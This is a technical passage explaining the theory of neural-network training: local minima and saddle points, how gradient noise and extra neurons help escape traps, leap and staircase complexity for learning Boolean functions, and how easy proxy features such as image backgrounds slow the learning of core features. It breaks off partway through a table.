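Gradient descent can stop wherever the gradient is zero. At a local minimum, no sufficiently small change to the weights lowers the loss. This is a trap in the strict sense if the loss there is higher than the best possible loss. At a saddle point, some small changes raise the loss and others lower it, so training can escape, though the surrounding slope may be so gentle that it stays there for a long time.

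A network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, can have the loss (ab − 1)². At a = b = 0, the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero. Changing either weight alone doesn't change the loss, but raising both to 0.1 lowers it to 0.980 and moving them in opposite directions raises it, so this point is a saddle. With a third weight and the loss (abc − 1)², raising all three to 0.1 lowers the loss only to 0.998. The curvature at zero is now also zero in every direction, so even an algorithm that measures curvature can't use it to find a direction that lowers the loss.

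In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a linear network of any depth is a global minimum, and all other stationary points are saddles. Linear networks multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinear operation in between. In networks with one hidden layer, every saddle curves downward in at least one direction, but deeper networks also have flatter saddles that do not.

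Kawaguchi extended the result to nonlinear networks by assuming that each path through the network is active or inactive at random, independently of the input. In a real network, the input determines which neurons are active, and its nonlinear behavior depends on this, so the extension doesn't rule out traps in ordinary networks.

Researchers had disagreed about whether even tiny networks have local minima. *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig, 2019) reviews the dispute over XOR, the parity of two bits. One analysis found no local minima, and another classified the suspected minima as saddle points. A later numerical study did find local minima, and more of them when the hidden layer was larger. In their own experiments on several classification problems, Bosman and colleagues found fewer local minima as the number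 of weights grew.

One intuition for this decrease is that a stationary point is a minimum only if the loss rises in every direction. If each of N directions were independently equally likely to curve up or down, the chance of a minimum would be 1 in 2^N. The directions aren't independent in practice, so this argument explains why saddles could be common but doesn't show that traps are absent.

### A trap with the right objective and unlimited data

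Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that suboptimal local minima can exist even when neither the reward nor the data is flawed. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A fixed "teacher" network adds up the outputs of several such neurons, whose weight vectors are perpendicular to one another. A "student" network of the same form is trained to match the teacher, using the exact average loss over all normally distributed inputs. The loss is zero if the student behaves exactly like the teacher and positive otherwise.

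Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each network size. With fewer than six neurons, it always seemed to find a perfect solution. It got stuck in 0.3% of runs with six neurons, 34.6% with ten and 94% with twenty. They then used exact arithmetic to prove that there was a local minimum next to the points where the stuck runs stopped.

In the trap for six neurons, five student neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron but also contain 0.31 of the sixth teacher neuron's direction. The remaining student neuron points partly the wrong way, with a coefficient of −0.60 where the correct value is 1. These errors mostly cancel, leaving a loss of 0.025.

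Correcting only the sixth neuron raises the loss to at least 0.32, because the other five still compensate for its old error, and correcting only those five raises it to at least 0.35. Correcting all six together lowers it to zero. This is the same pattern as reciprocal sign epistasis.

The trapped student still approximates the teacher well. Always predicting the teacher's average output would give a loss of about 1.02, so the student accounts for more than 97% of the variation. As on Goldberg's three-bit function, the solution an optimizer settles on may be only slightly worse than the best one. The gap could be larger in other networks.

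### How extra neurons open a way out

Suppose a student network stuck at a local minimum gains an extra neuron with zero output weight. The network's output and loss stay the same, but training can now adjust the new neuron. If the network's remaining error correlates with the output of some possible neuron, adding that neuron with a small weight of the right sign lowers the loss, so the old minimum is now a saddle point. Splitting an existing neuron into two equal halves can have the same effect, because training can then change each half differently.

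Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that the traps form families according to how many student neurons point the wrong way. They simulated training from 10,000 random starts with a teacher of 17 neurons. These are the shares of runs that reached each family, leaving out other outcomes:

| Neurons pointing the wrong way | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
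|---|---|---|---|
| None (perfect solution) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| One | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| Three | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| Four | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

One extra neuron eliminated the simplest traps but not the more complex ones. Safran and Shamir had found no traps with two or more extra neurons and conjectured that a wide enough student might have none. The few runs that still failed with 19 neurons suggest that two extra neurons are not always enough. In a separate comparison by Huang and colleagues, plain gradient descent succeeded in 64% of runs with one extra neuron and 77.5% with two, so how much extra neurons help is less certain than whether they help.

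Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* that adding neurons to a student network cannot always remove every trap. Their teacher has two inputs and three neurons, with weight vectors at 0°, 150° and 240°, and every student with three or more neurons has at least one bad local minimum. The traps in wider students come from splitting one neuron of the three-neuron trap into several that point in the same direction, where moving them slightly apart does not lower the loss. The proof shows that these traps exist, but not how often training reaches them.

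Zimmermann and colleagues also found that such traps disappear when the network has a skip connection, a trainable linear map from the input straight to the output. A ReLU neuron with weighted sum z outputs |z|/2 + z/2, and the skip connection can correct any error in the linear part, z/2. Neurons then no longer have to offset each other's linear errors, which account for the increases calculated above for partly corrected students.

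The theorem says that every local minimum with nonnegative output weights is perfect if the teacher's weight vectors lie in a plane, all its output weights are positive, and the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary. The skip connection changes which small steps are available but not the intended solution, just as recoding a bit string does.

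These results concern small networks and an exact average loss. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) describes a more general finding for training on a finite data set. ReLU networks still have regions of weight space with bad minima, but these regions are relatively rare when the network is somewhat larger than necessary.

### Escape by gradient noise

Engineers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Errors in these estimates add noise to the updates. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan showed in *An Alternative View* (2018) how this noise can carry training past a local minimum.

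Each update in stochastic gradient descent combines a step down the true gradient with a random displacement. The algorithm then calculates its next gradient at the displaced point. On average, it therefore follows the slope of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average loss over the surrounding points that the noise can reach. This smoothing may remove a narrow local minimum but leaves a wide one.

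Suppose one well is 0.1 units wide and 1 unit deep, another is 2 units wide and 0.8 deep, and the noise averages the loss over a window 1 unit wide. The narrow well fills only a tenth of the window, so its depth shrinks to 0.1, while the wide well keeps its depth of 0.8 near its center. Smoothing helps if the narrow well is a trap, but makes the objective more misleading if that well is the best solution.

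Kleinberg and colleagues proved that SGD gets close to a particular point and stays there with probability at least one half, provided the smoothed slope leads toward that point strongly enough and the learning rate is suitable. The point need not be the best minimum of the original loss. They observed such slopes along the training paths of modern networks. In their one-dimensional example, SGD got stuck in small dips with too little noise and wandered randomly with too much, so they started with strong noise and reduced it in stages.

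Later work qualifies the idea that SGD readily escapes local minima. Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence, Sticking and Escape*, proved that under suitable conditions on the noise, SGD on a one-dimensional landscape first settles at the minimum of the basin where it starts, unless it starts too close to a local maximum. Over longer periods, the type of noise matters. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) shows that when large fluctuations are fairly common but limited in size, SGD spends almost all its time at the widest minima.

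Step size has an effect even without noise. If a minimum has curvature above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step of ordinary gradient descent overshoots by more than the last. This limit is 200 when η = 0.01. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives how far below the limit SGD settles. The gap grows with the learning rate and with noise in the most sharply curved direction, so smaller batches, which are noisier, produce flatter solutions. Experiments on several types of network confirmed the predicted relationship with batch size.

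All these mechanisms favor solutions according to width or curvature. They help a network reach the intended behavior only if that behavior has the wider basin or the flatter minimum, and a proxy could have either.

### Which parts of the theory transfer

The limits on correlational queries provably carry over to gradient descent when it learns from approximate averages. The path of a single network under mutation also provably carries over, provided the mutations are independent and small enough that the loss is approximately linear. However, the noise in Whitelam and colleagues' limit is equally strong in all directions, while the noise in SGD depends on the data and the current weights.

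Trap functions carry over to gradient descent by analogy. Safran and Shamir's student network gets stuck in a way that resembles the deception Goldberg and Bethke described, since partial corrections raise the loss and a joint correction removes it. But the rule that several peaks require reciprocal sign epistasis holds only for discrete landscapes such as those of bit strings. The loss can have two separate minima along a single continuous weight, even if that weight doesn't interact with any other. Smoothing by gradient noise is only loosely comparable to schema averaging, because it averages over nearby weights, while a schema averages over strings that may differ in nearly every position.

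The Schema Theorem and the building block hypothesis don't transfer, because gradient descent on one network has no population to select from and no crossover. Whitley's proof that a fully deceptive attractor is the complement of the best string doesn't transfer either, because a continuous weight has no single opposite value. The running times of the (1+1) EA on traps also don't predict how long a network will stay in a local minimum.

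## How gradient descent learns functions whose parts interact

A parity of many bits is very hard for gradient descent to learn because no smaller group of its bits correlates with the answer. Most functions also contain terms that involve fewer bits, and a network that has learned those can find the larger terms much sooner. The Walsh expansion shows when this will happen, though the theory of deceptive objectives uses it differently.

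### The staircase property

Suppose the input is a string of d random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the target depends on only a few of them, called z₁, z₂ and so on. The network starts with no information about which bits these are. It trains by online SGD, which uses new random examples at every step. The Walsh expansion writes the target as a weighted sum of products of bits.

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares two targets, z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃. A linear method, which only adjusts the weights of fixed features, needs at least order d³ examples to learn either one. A two-layer neural network can learn the second target from order d examples, but it can't learn the first from that few.

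The second target has the staircase property, which means every product of two or more bits contains another product from the target with exactly one bit fewer. The merged-staircase property is more general. It requires only that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has this property because the last term adds no new bit. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ lacks it because z₃ and z₄ first appear together.

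Abbe and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer networks can learn a target from on the order of d examples only if it has the merged-staircase property, and that almost every target with the property can be learned this way. The exceptions depend on exact symmetries. For example, the three bits in z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃ are interchangeable, so training gives them equal weights and then needs many more steps to distinguish them.

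### Computing the leap

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extended the theory to targets whose terms add several bits at once. Each ordering of a target's terms has a largest number of new bits that any single term adds to those before it. The target's leap is the smallest such number across all orderings.

| Target | New bits per term, in the best order | Leap |
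|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄ | 3, 1 | 3 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 |

The predicted number of online SGD steps is of order d^max(leap − 1, 1), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100 input bits, that is about 100 steps for the first target in the table and about a million for the last, up to constant factors. The first target is the last target plus extra terms, and those terms make the same product much easier to learn.

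### Why several bits at once take so long

Abbe and colleagues explain the step count with a rough calculation. Suppose the target is a product of D of the d input bits, and each of a neuron's weights starts with a size of about 1/√d. The average push on the weight of a relevant bit is proportional to the product of the neuron's weights on the other D − 1 relevant bits, which is about d^(−(D−1)/2). The push doesn't shrink as d grows if the target is a single bit, but for a product of four bits out of 100 it is smaller by a factor of 1,000.

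Random variation between examples also moves the weights, by an amount that doesn't shrink with D. If c is the step size, two conditions determine the number of steps T:

1. The random movements add up to about c√T. This must stay below the starting weight of 1/√d, so c can be at most 1/√(Td).
2. The pushes add up to about cT × d^(−(D−1)/2). This must reach 1/√d to double the weight.

Together, these conditions require T to be at least d^(D−1). Once the relevant weights have grown, the push on each is larger, so the remaining growth is faster. The case D = 1 takes on the order of d steps because a constant push still has to raise the weight from 1/√d to about 1 with a small enough step size.

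In a staircase, the term z₁ first gives some neurons a large weight on z₁. The gradient on the weight for z₂ from the term z₁z₂ then no longer contains a small factor, so z₂ is about as easy to find as z₁ was. The same happens for z₃ and z₄.

When the target function is a single product of bits, gradient descent increases the relevant weights only in neurons whose starting weights have a suitable combination of signs, about half of the total. It shrinks those weights in the other neurons. A network with many neurons will almost certainly contain some in which the relevant weights grow.

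### Learning from plateau to plateau

When a target's terms add several bits at a time, the error falls in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 300 neurons on 100 input bits. The target had four terms, the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits, so successive terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits.

The network learned the terms one after another, with waits of order d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. For 100 bits, the waits are 100 steps, a million, another million and 100 million, up to constant factors. Each term contributes 1 to the mean squared error until the network learns it, so the error starts at 4 and drops by about 1 each time.

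During a plateau, the weights are close to a saddle point. The network has already fitted the earlier terms, so they no longer produce a gradient. The next term produces only a tiny gradient because the weights on its new bits are still small. The loss (abc − 1)² is flat around a = b = c = 0 for the same reason. Once the new weights are large enough to affect the output, the network fits the term quickly and moves on to the next saddle.

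Abbe and colleagues saw similar plateaus in five-layer networks learning the target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆. The plateaus became more pronounced as the input size increased from 50 to 400 bits.

The leap measures only how long it takes to find the relevant inputs. A two-layer network trained on z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, with 50 normally distributed inputs, found the three relevant ones quickly but then struggled to fit the terms. A five-layer network found a better fit sooner.

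### What is proved

The step count is a conjecture for ordinary fully connected networks, again apart from exceptional targets. The 2022 paper proved the leap-1 case for very wide two-layer networks. For larger leaps, the 2023 proof covers two-layer networks when the inputs are normally distributed and each term of the target contains the previous one. It also uses a modified training procedure that trains the first layer before the second and limits the size of the weights after each step.

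Even in this setting, the proof doesn't fully explain the plateaus. If the largest leap is five and the step size is fixed, the proof gives a wait of order d^3.5 for a leap of four, but the wait in the experiment was of order d^3. Abbe and colleagues could prove the shorter wait by changing the step size between terms, but only when each leap is larger than the last. They don't know how ordinary training achieves the shorter wait with a constant step size.

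With normally distributed inputs, a coordinate can appear squared or to a higher power, and it counts toward the leap once for each degree. The leap then also depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, the target z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ has a leap of 1 in its original coordinates. If u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, the same target is √2u₁ + (u₁² − u₂²)/2. Here u₂ appears only as a square, so the leap is 2. The larger value applies to a network whose random starting weights favor no direction.

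Abbe and colleagues also proved that learning from correlational statistical queries takes at least order d^leap queries on binary inputs. This lower bound matches the predicted computing time of SGD, since each of its d^(leap−1) steps calculates d gradient entries per neuron.

Such bounds assume worst-case errors in the answers, which differ from the sampling noise in real training. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) avoided this assumption in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*. They proved that, for normally distributed inputs and a loss based on correlation, standard SGD needs at least order d^max(k − 1, 1) steps, where k is the lowest degree of any term in the target. Their result explains the wait before SGD learns the first term but not the later plateaus.

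### How a smaller term acts as partial credit

A product of 2k bits has a leap of 2k and takes order d^(2k−1) steps to learn. If the target also includes the product of the first k bits, the leap falls to k, because the network can learn those bits first and then the other k. For six bits out of 100, adding a three-bit term reduces the predicted number of steps from about 10 billion to 10,000, and a full staircase reduces it to about 100. The smaller terms don't help linear methods, which still need at least order d^(2k) examples.

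The smaller term works like partial credit for finding half of the bits, so it helps only if it shares bits with the larger term. Adding z₅ to z₁z₂z₃z₄ leaves the leap at 4, because knowing z₅ doesn't help find the other four bits.

The learner must also be able to build on what it has found. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) compares adaptive learners, which choose each query based on earlier answers, with non-adaptive learners, which fix all their queries in advance. On the four-term staircase, adaptive learners need order d correlational queries and non-adaptive learners need order d⁴. The paper compares non-adaptive learners to a single gradient step, which cannot use z₁ to find z₂.

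### Flat objectives and misleading ones

A large leap slows learning but does not make the objective deceptive. Barzilai and Shamir distinguish landscapes with many poor local minima from those that are "too flat", where the true gradient is much smaller than the noise from sampling examples. On a flat landscape, the weights move almost at random. With d inputs, a random direction has a correlation of about 1/√d with the right one, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs.

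Barzilai and Shamir's most extreme example is the sine of a weighted sum of the inputs, where the hidden weights form a vector of length √d. Parity is a special case. They proved that a two-layer network makes almost no progress on this target for at least e^(d^(1/3)) steps. This holds even if the network's neurons compute sines, so that a single neuron could match the target exactly.

Using a larger batch helps when the objective is nearly flat, but not when training is stuck at a bad local minimum. On z₁z₂z₃z₄, averaging over enough examples would reveal the small gradient toward the right bits. In Safran and Shamir's student network, the loss was already an exact average over all possible inputs, and training still stopped at a bad local minimum.

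A flat objective can still leave the designer with a proxy if training stops too early. At the first plateau in the 300-neuron experiment, the network predicted z₁ and ignored the other three terms. The designer could not have told from the loss curve alone whether there was more to learn. But the network had learned a correct part of the target, and further training could build on it, whereas a search caught in a trap would first have to undo some of its progress.

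### Two uses of the Walsh expansion

The theory of deception applies the Walsh expansion to an objective, a function that scores candidate solutions written as strings of bits. The search looks for the string with the highest score. In the theory of leaps, the expansion is applied to a target function, which gives the correct output for each input string. The network has to predict that output for every string. The candidate solutions are now settings of the network's weights, which don't appear in the expansion.

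The same function can therefore be hard to maximize but easy to learn. Goldberg's three-bit function is fully deceptive as an objective, but it has a leap of 1 as a target, because each bit has its own term in the Walsh expansion and the larger products add no new bits. The first bit's term, 4s₁, leads a search away from the maximum at 111, but it is accurate as a prediction, because strings that start with 0 score 8 points more on average than those that start with 1.

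Reversing the sign of the three-bit coefficient makes the objective fully easy but doesn't change the leap, because the leap depends only on which coefficients are nonzero. Deception also depends on their signs and sizes.

Every function that is fully deceptive in Liepins and Vose's sense has a leap of 1. All its order-one contests favor the wrong value, so every single-bit coefficient is nonzero. Some of these functions may still take longer to learn than the leap predicts, such as those that depend only on the number of 1s and therefore treat all bits alike, as z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃ does. Goldberg's function doesn't have that symmetry because its single-bit coefficients are 4, 2 and 1.

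Parity is the opposite case. The product of 20 bits is easy to maximize, since half of all strings have the highest score and random guessing takes two tries on average. But it has a leap of 20 as a target function to learn.

A large leap therefore isn't evidence that an objective is deceptive, and a leap of 1 doesn't rule deception out. To test for deception in network training, one would have to examine the loss as a function of the weights. The leap describes only one feature of that function, the size of its gradient while the weights on undiscovered inputs are still small.

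### Learning more from each label

The predicted step counts assume that training minimizes squared error and uses each example only once. The gradient then reveals only correlations with the correct output, or label. Training can find relevant inputs sooner if its updates also depend on a nonlinear function of the label.

A different loss function can have this effect. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a target that adds all four products of three bits chosen from z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄. Its leap is 3, so squared error requires order d³ queries. Absolute error requires only order d. The possible outputs are:

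| Number of −1s among the four bits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Share of inputs | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

The average of the output times z₁ is exactly zero because the rare outputs of 4 and −4 cancel the effect of the common ones. The gradient of the absolute error depends only on whether the output is above or below the network's prediction, so if the network starts by predicting zero, outputs of 4 and 2 have the same effect on the gradient. The rare outputs then no longer cancel the common ones, and the average of the output's sign times z₁ is −1/8. This nonzero correlation identifies z₁ as relevant, and the other three bits have the same correlation.

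Joshi and colleagues point out that changing the loss doesn't help when the label has only two possible values. Any function of such a label is a multiple of the label plus a constant, so it adds no information, and parity is still hard to learn. But some targets that take more than two values and depend on P bits have a leap of P − 1 under squared error and only 1 with unrestricted statistical queries.

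Using the same examples twice can also help, even with squared error. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) explains this as "hidden progress". The first gradient step moves a neuron's weights slightly in the direction of each training input, by an amount that depends on the input's label. When the same input is used again, the neuron's response to it therefore depends on the label. The second gradient multiplies this response by the label, which creates a nonlinear function of the label.

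One target was based on z³ − 3z, where z is a hidden direction in normally distributed inputs. The label times z averages zero, so a gradient that reveals only correlations cannot find the direction at first. The cubed label times z averages 324, which does reveal it. In simulations with d = 5,000 input dimensions and batches of 15,000 examples, two steps on the same batch produced a clear correlation with the hidden direction, while two steps on fresh batches produced none. Training on one new example per step would need on the order of d² steps, or 25 million.

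Dandi and colleagues showed that when examples are reused, order d examples are enough to learn a large class of targets, whatever their leap. This disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could reduce the number of examples only to order d^max(leap/2, 1). Dandi and colleagues also note that real data sets contain many similar examples, so even a single pass over the data may benefit in the same way.

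Reusing batches doesn't solve the problem for some symmetric targets. If the label is the same for z and −z, any function of the label is too, so its product with z still averages to zero. Dandi and colleagues found that gradient descent couldn't learn such a direction in a fixed number of steps as d grew, with either fresh or reused batches. The product z₁z₂z₃ of normally distributed inputs also remains hard to learn, because of a more complicated symmetry.

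Symmetry also slows learning when the target is made from several identical neurons. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron has a leap of 1 but the sum of two has a leap of 2. Swapping the two neurons doesn't change the target, so the difference between their directions has no linear effect on the label. Training first finds the direction halfway between them, then separates them using a weaker quadratic signal.

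### Newer measures and structured inputs

Because nonlinear functions of the label can reveal so much, researchers have developed measures of difficulty that allow algorithms to use them. *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines such a measure for targets that depend on a few hidden directions in normally distributed inputs. Its exponent, which allows any transformation of the label, is never larger than the one based on correlations and can be much smaller. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) compares the number of examples needed to learn polynomial targets with a fixed number of hidden directions. Known results for gradient training require order d^(p−1) examples, where the exponent p measures the target's difficulty for correlational methods. The lower bound for correlational methods is order d^(p/2), while an algorithm that first transforms the labels needs only about d. If the number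 of hidden directions grows with d, however, even unrestricted statistical queries can require an arbitrarily high power of d.

The algorithms that need the fewest examples are often specialized. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) reports that standard networks trained by gradient descent can learn from close to the minimum number of examples any method would need. The result applies to generic targets, so special cases such as parity remain difficult.

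*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) generalizes staircase functions to hierarchical staircase functions, which build each new term from a limited number of earlier ones over many levels. The paper uses them to separate networks with a fixed number of layers from networks whose depth grows logarithmically.

All of these results assume that the inputs have no structure that reveals which of them are relevant. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) shows how hard parities can be to learn without such structure. For an unknown parity of ten out of 100 unstructured bits, its bound implies that doing noticeably better than chance takes either at least about 13,000 statistical queries or answers accurate to about one part in 13,000.

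A simple bias in the inputs can remove the difficulty. If each bit is independently +1 three-quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, its average is 0.5, and the target z₁z₂z₃ has an average of 0.125. The average of the target times z₁ is the average of z₂z₃, or 0.25. For a bit outside the target, the corresponding average is only 0.5 × 0.125, or about 0.06. Each of the three relevant bits now correlates with the target individually, so the leap falls from 3 to 1. In 2020, Amit Daniely and Eran Malach showed that gradient descent on a neural network can learn parities under a different change to the input distribution.

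## When an easy feature competes with the intended one

A smaller term speeds up learning when it is part of the target, as in a staircase. Training data can also contain an easier property that only correlates with the correct label, and learning it first slows down the rest of learning. This property is the proxy feature, and the property that determines the label is the core feature. In Waterbirds, a standard image dataset, the task is to classify birds as landbirds or waterbirds. The bird itself is the core feature, and the background is a proxy because most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water.

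### Why fitting the proxy slows the core feature

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained an image network on the Waterbirds dataset and, every few passes through the training data, tested it on the bird alone and on the background alone. For landbirds on land, the network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

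Suppose the background matches the label in 90% of the images. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, under which each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. An untrained network gives each label 50%, so every example pulls with a strength of 0.5. The network fits the background first because it is easier to detect. From the background alone, its best prediction is the matching label with 90% confidence. The matching images then pull with a strength of 0.1 and the others with 0.9, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. This leaves 36% of the original strength for learning about the bird.

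Here, a step toward the core feature still lowers the loss, though by less than before. In the trap in Safran and Shamir's student network, correcting one part of the solution raised the loss. The objective here also favors the core feature, since a network that uses only the background gets 10% of the images wrong. Those images now supply half of the remaining pull toward the core feature.

### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

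*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. In its example, one feature appears in every input of a class, another appears in only some, and the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) showed that a small change in the data can make a network rely on an easy feature instead of the intended ones. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard regularizers did not restore the curved boundary.

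Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength interact, in networks so wide that their weights barely move during training. "Features" here are directions in the network's gradients, which may not match anything a person could name. The theorem describes the end of training with a penalty on large weights, so starvation in this sense is more than a delay in learning the weaker feature. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs instead of large weights. This prevents very confident predictions based on the strong feature alone, which leaves some error for the weaker feature to correct.

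Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use simple features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needed fewer straight pieces to make full use of it. In one of their data sets, each of 50 coordinates predicted the label perfectly. A single cut separated the classes on the first coordinate, while on the other 49 the classes alternated in five bands. Shuffling the first coordinate's values among the examples reduced trained networks to guessing, and shuffling the other 49 made essentially no difference. When each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, networks again relied on the simpler feature, the digit.

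In those experiments the simple feature was always right, so nothing in the training data favored the others. In a further experiment, closer to a deceptive objective, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple coordinate so that it could predict at most 95% of labels correctly, and the networks still relied on it alone. These earlier demonstrations depended on data sets built around known features, so Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined the bias more generally for networks with one hidden layer, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*.

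### Boolean features of adjustable difficulty

The number of straight pieces is a poor guide to how long gradient descent takes to learn a feature. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) therefore used parities and staircases, functions whose learning times researchers already understood. Their inputs are again random strings of +1s and −1s. One group of c bits determines the core feature, which always equals the label. A separate group of s bits determines the proxy, and the remaining bits are irrelevant. The proxy matches the label with probability λ, so it is useless at λ = 0.5 and perfect at λ = 1.

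Qiu and colleagues calculated how much more strongly the first gradient pulls on a relevant bit than on an irrelevant one when both features are parities. For suitable neurons, the sizes of these differences are:

- for a proxy bit, (λ − ½) × |ξ_(s−1) − ξ_(s+1)|
- for a core bit, ½ × |ξ_(c−1) − ξ_(c+1)|

Here ξ_k is the majority function's Walsh coefficient for a product of k bits. The majority function outputs whichever sign is more common among its inputs, and it appears in the formula because a ReLU neuron with equal weights is active when most of its inputs are +1.

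In an example with seven input bits, a two-bit proxy, a four-bit core feature and λ = 0.9, the coefficients are ξ₁ = 0.3125, ξ₃ = −0.0625 and ξ₅ = 0.0625. The proxy difference is 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15 and the core difference is 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625, so the proxy's initial signal is 2.4 times as strong as the core feature's. With 21 input bits and the same features and λ, the ratio is about 14. The two signals are equal at λ = 0.67 for seven bits and at λ = 0.53 for 21, so on long inputs even a weakly correlated proxy can have the larger early gradient.

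Fazla and Hashemi derived a condition of the same form for very wide networks. The network learns the proxy first if the proxy's strength times (2λ − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength. They also proved that, under this condition, the expected loss on examples where the proxy is wrong is initially higher than random guessing would give.

Once the network has fitted the proxy, the gradient toward the core feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation. The Waterbirds calculation above is the case λ = 0.9.

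| Agreement between proxy and label (λ) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining gradient toward the core feature | 96% | 64% | 36% | 19% | 4% | 0% |

### How long the delay lasts

Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 100 hidden neurons on a continuous supply of new examples. They measured how long the network's predictions took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data, where the proxy agrees with the label only half the time. They repeated the main experiments 30 times.

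The correlation made little difference until λ reached about 0.8, after which the delay grew sharply. This fits the table, where the gradient loses only about a third of its strength by 0.8 but nearly all of it by 0.99. Simpler proxies generally caused longer delays, because the network fits them sooner and so does more of its training with the weaker gradient. Even a proxy almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning noticeably. With unlimited data, however, the delay always ended, and even at λ = 0.99 the networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

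Networks don't always learn the proxy before they start learning the core feature. With a 4-bit parity as the proxy and a 10-bit parity as the core feature, the network first followed the proxy almost completely. With staircases of 7 and 14 bits, it learned parts of both at the same time. This matters for methods that use a partly trained network's mistakes to find the examples on which the proxy is wrong. Two such methods worked in the parity case, but on harder staircase and image tasks, the examples they selected overlapped poorly with the ones they were meant to find.

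### Separate subnetworks and last-layer retraining

Qiu and colleagues found two groups of hidden neurons in the trained networks, one with large weights on the proxy bits and the other with large weights on the core bits. Almost all the proxy neurons stayed in that group, and the core feature developed in neurons that had not responded strongly to the proxy early in training. Image networks showed a similar division. In one trained on Waterbirds, 135 neurons were useful for identifying the bird and 72 for identifying the background, with only six in both groups.

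The network retains the proxy after it has learned the core feature. At λ of about 0.9, the proxy neurons kept their weights even after long training, while at about 0.6 they faded. The loss function explains much of this. When the network has learned only the proxy, the output that minimizes the loss is log(λ/(1 − λ)), which is 2.2 for λ = 0.9. Once the core feature also contributes a large output, the proxy contribution that minimizes the loss falls to about half that, or 1.1. It stays above zero because a little reliance on the proxy still makes the network more confident on most examples. For λ = 0.6, the corresponding contribution is only 0.2.

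If the network already represents the core feature, a designer can reduce this reliance with last-layer retraining, which freezes everything except the output weights and refits those, preferably on balanced data. The table gives the average output weights of the two groups of neurons.

| Training of the last layer | Parity: core | Parity: proxy | Staircase: core | Staircase: proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
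| Original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on the same correlated data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
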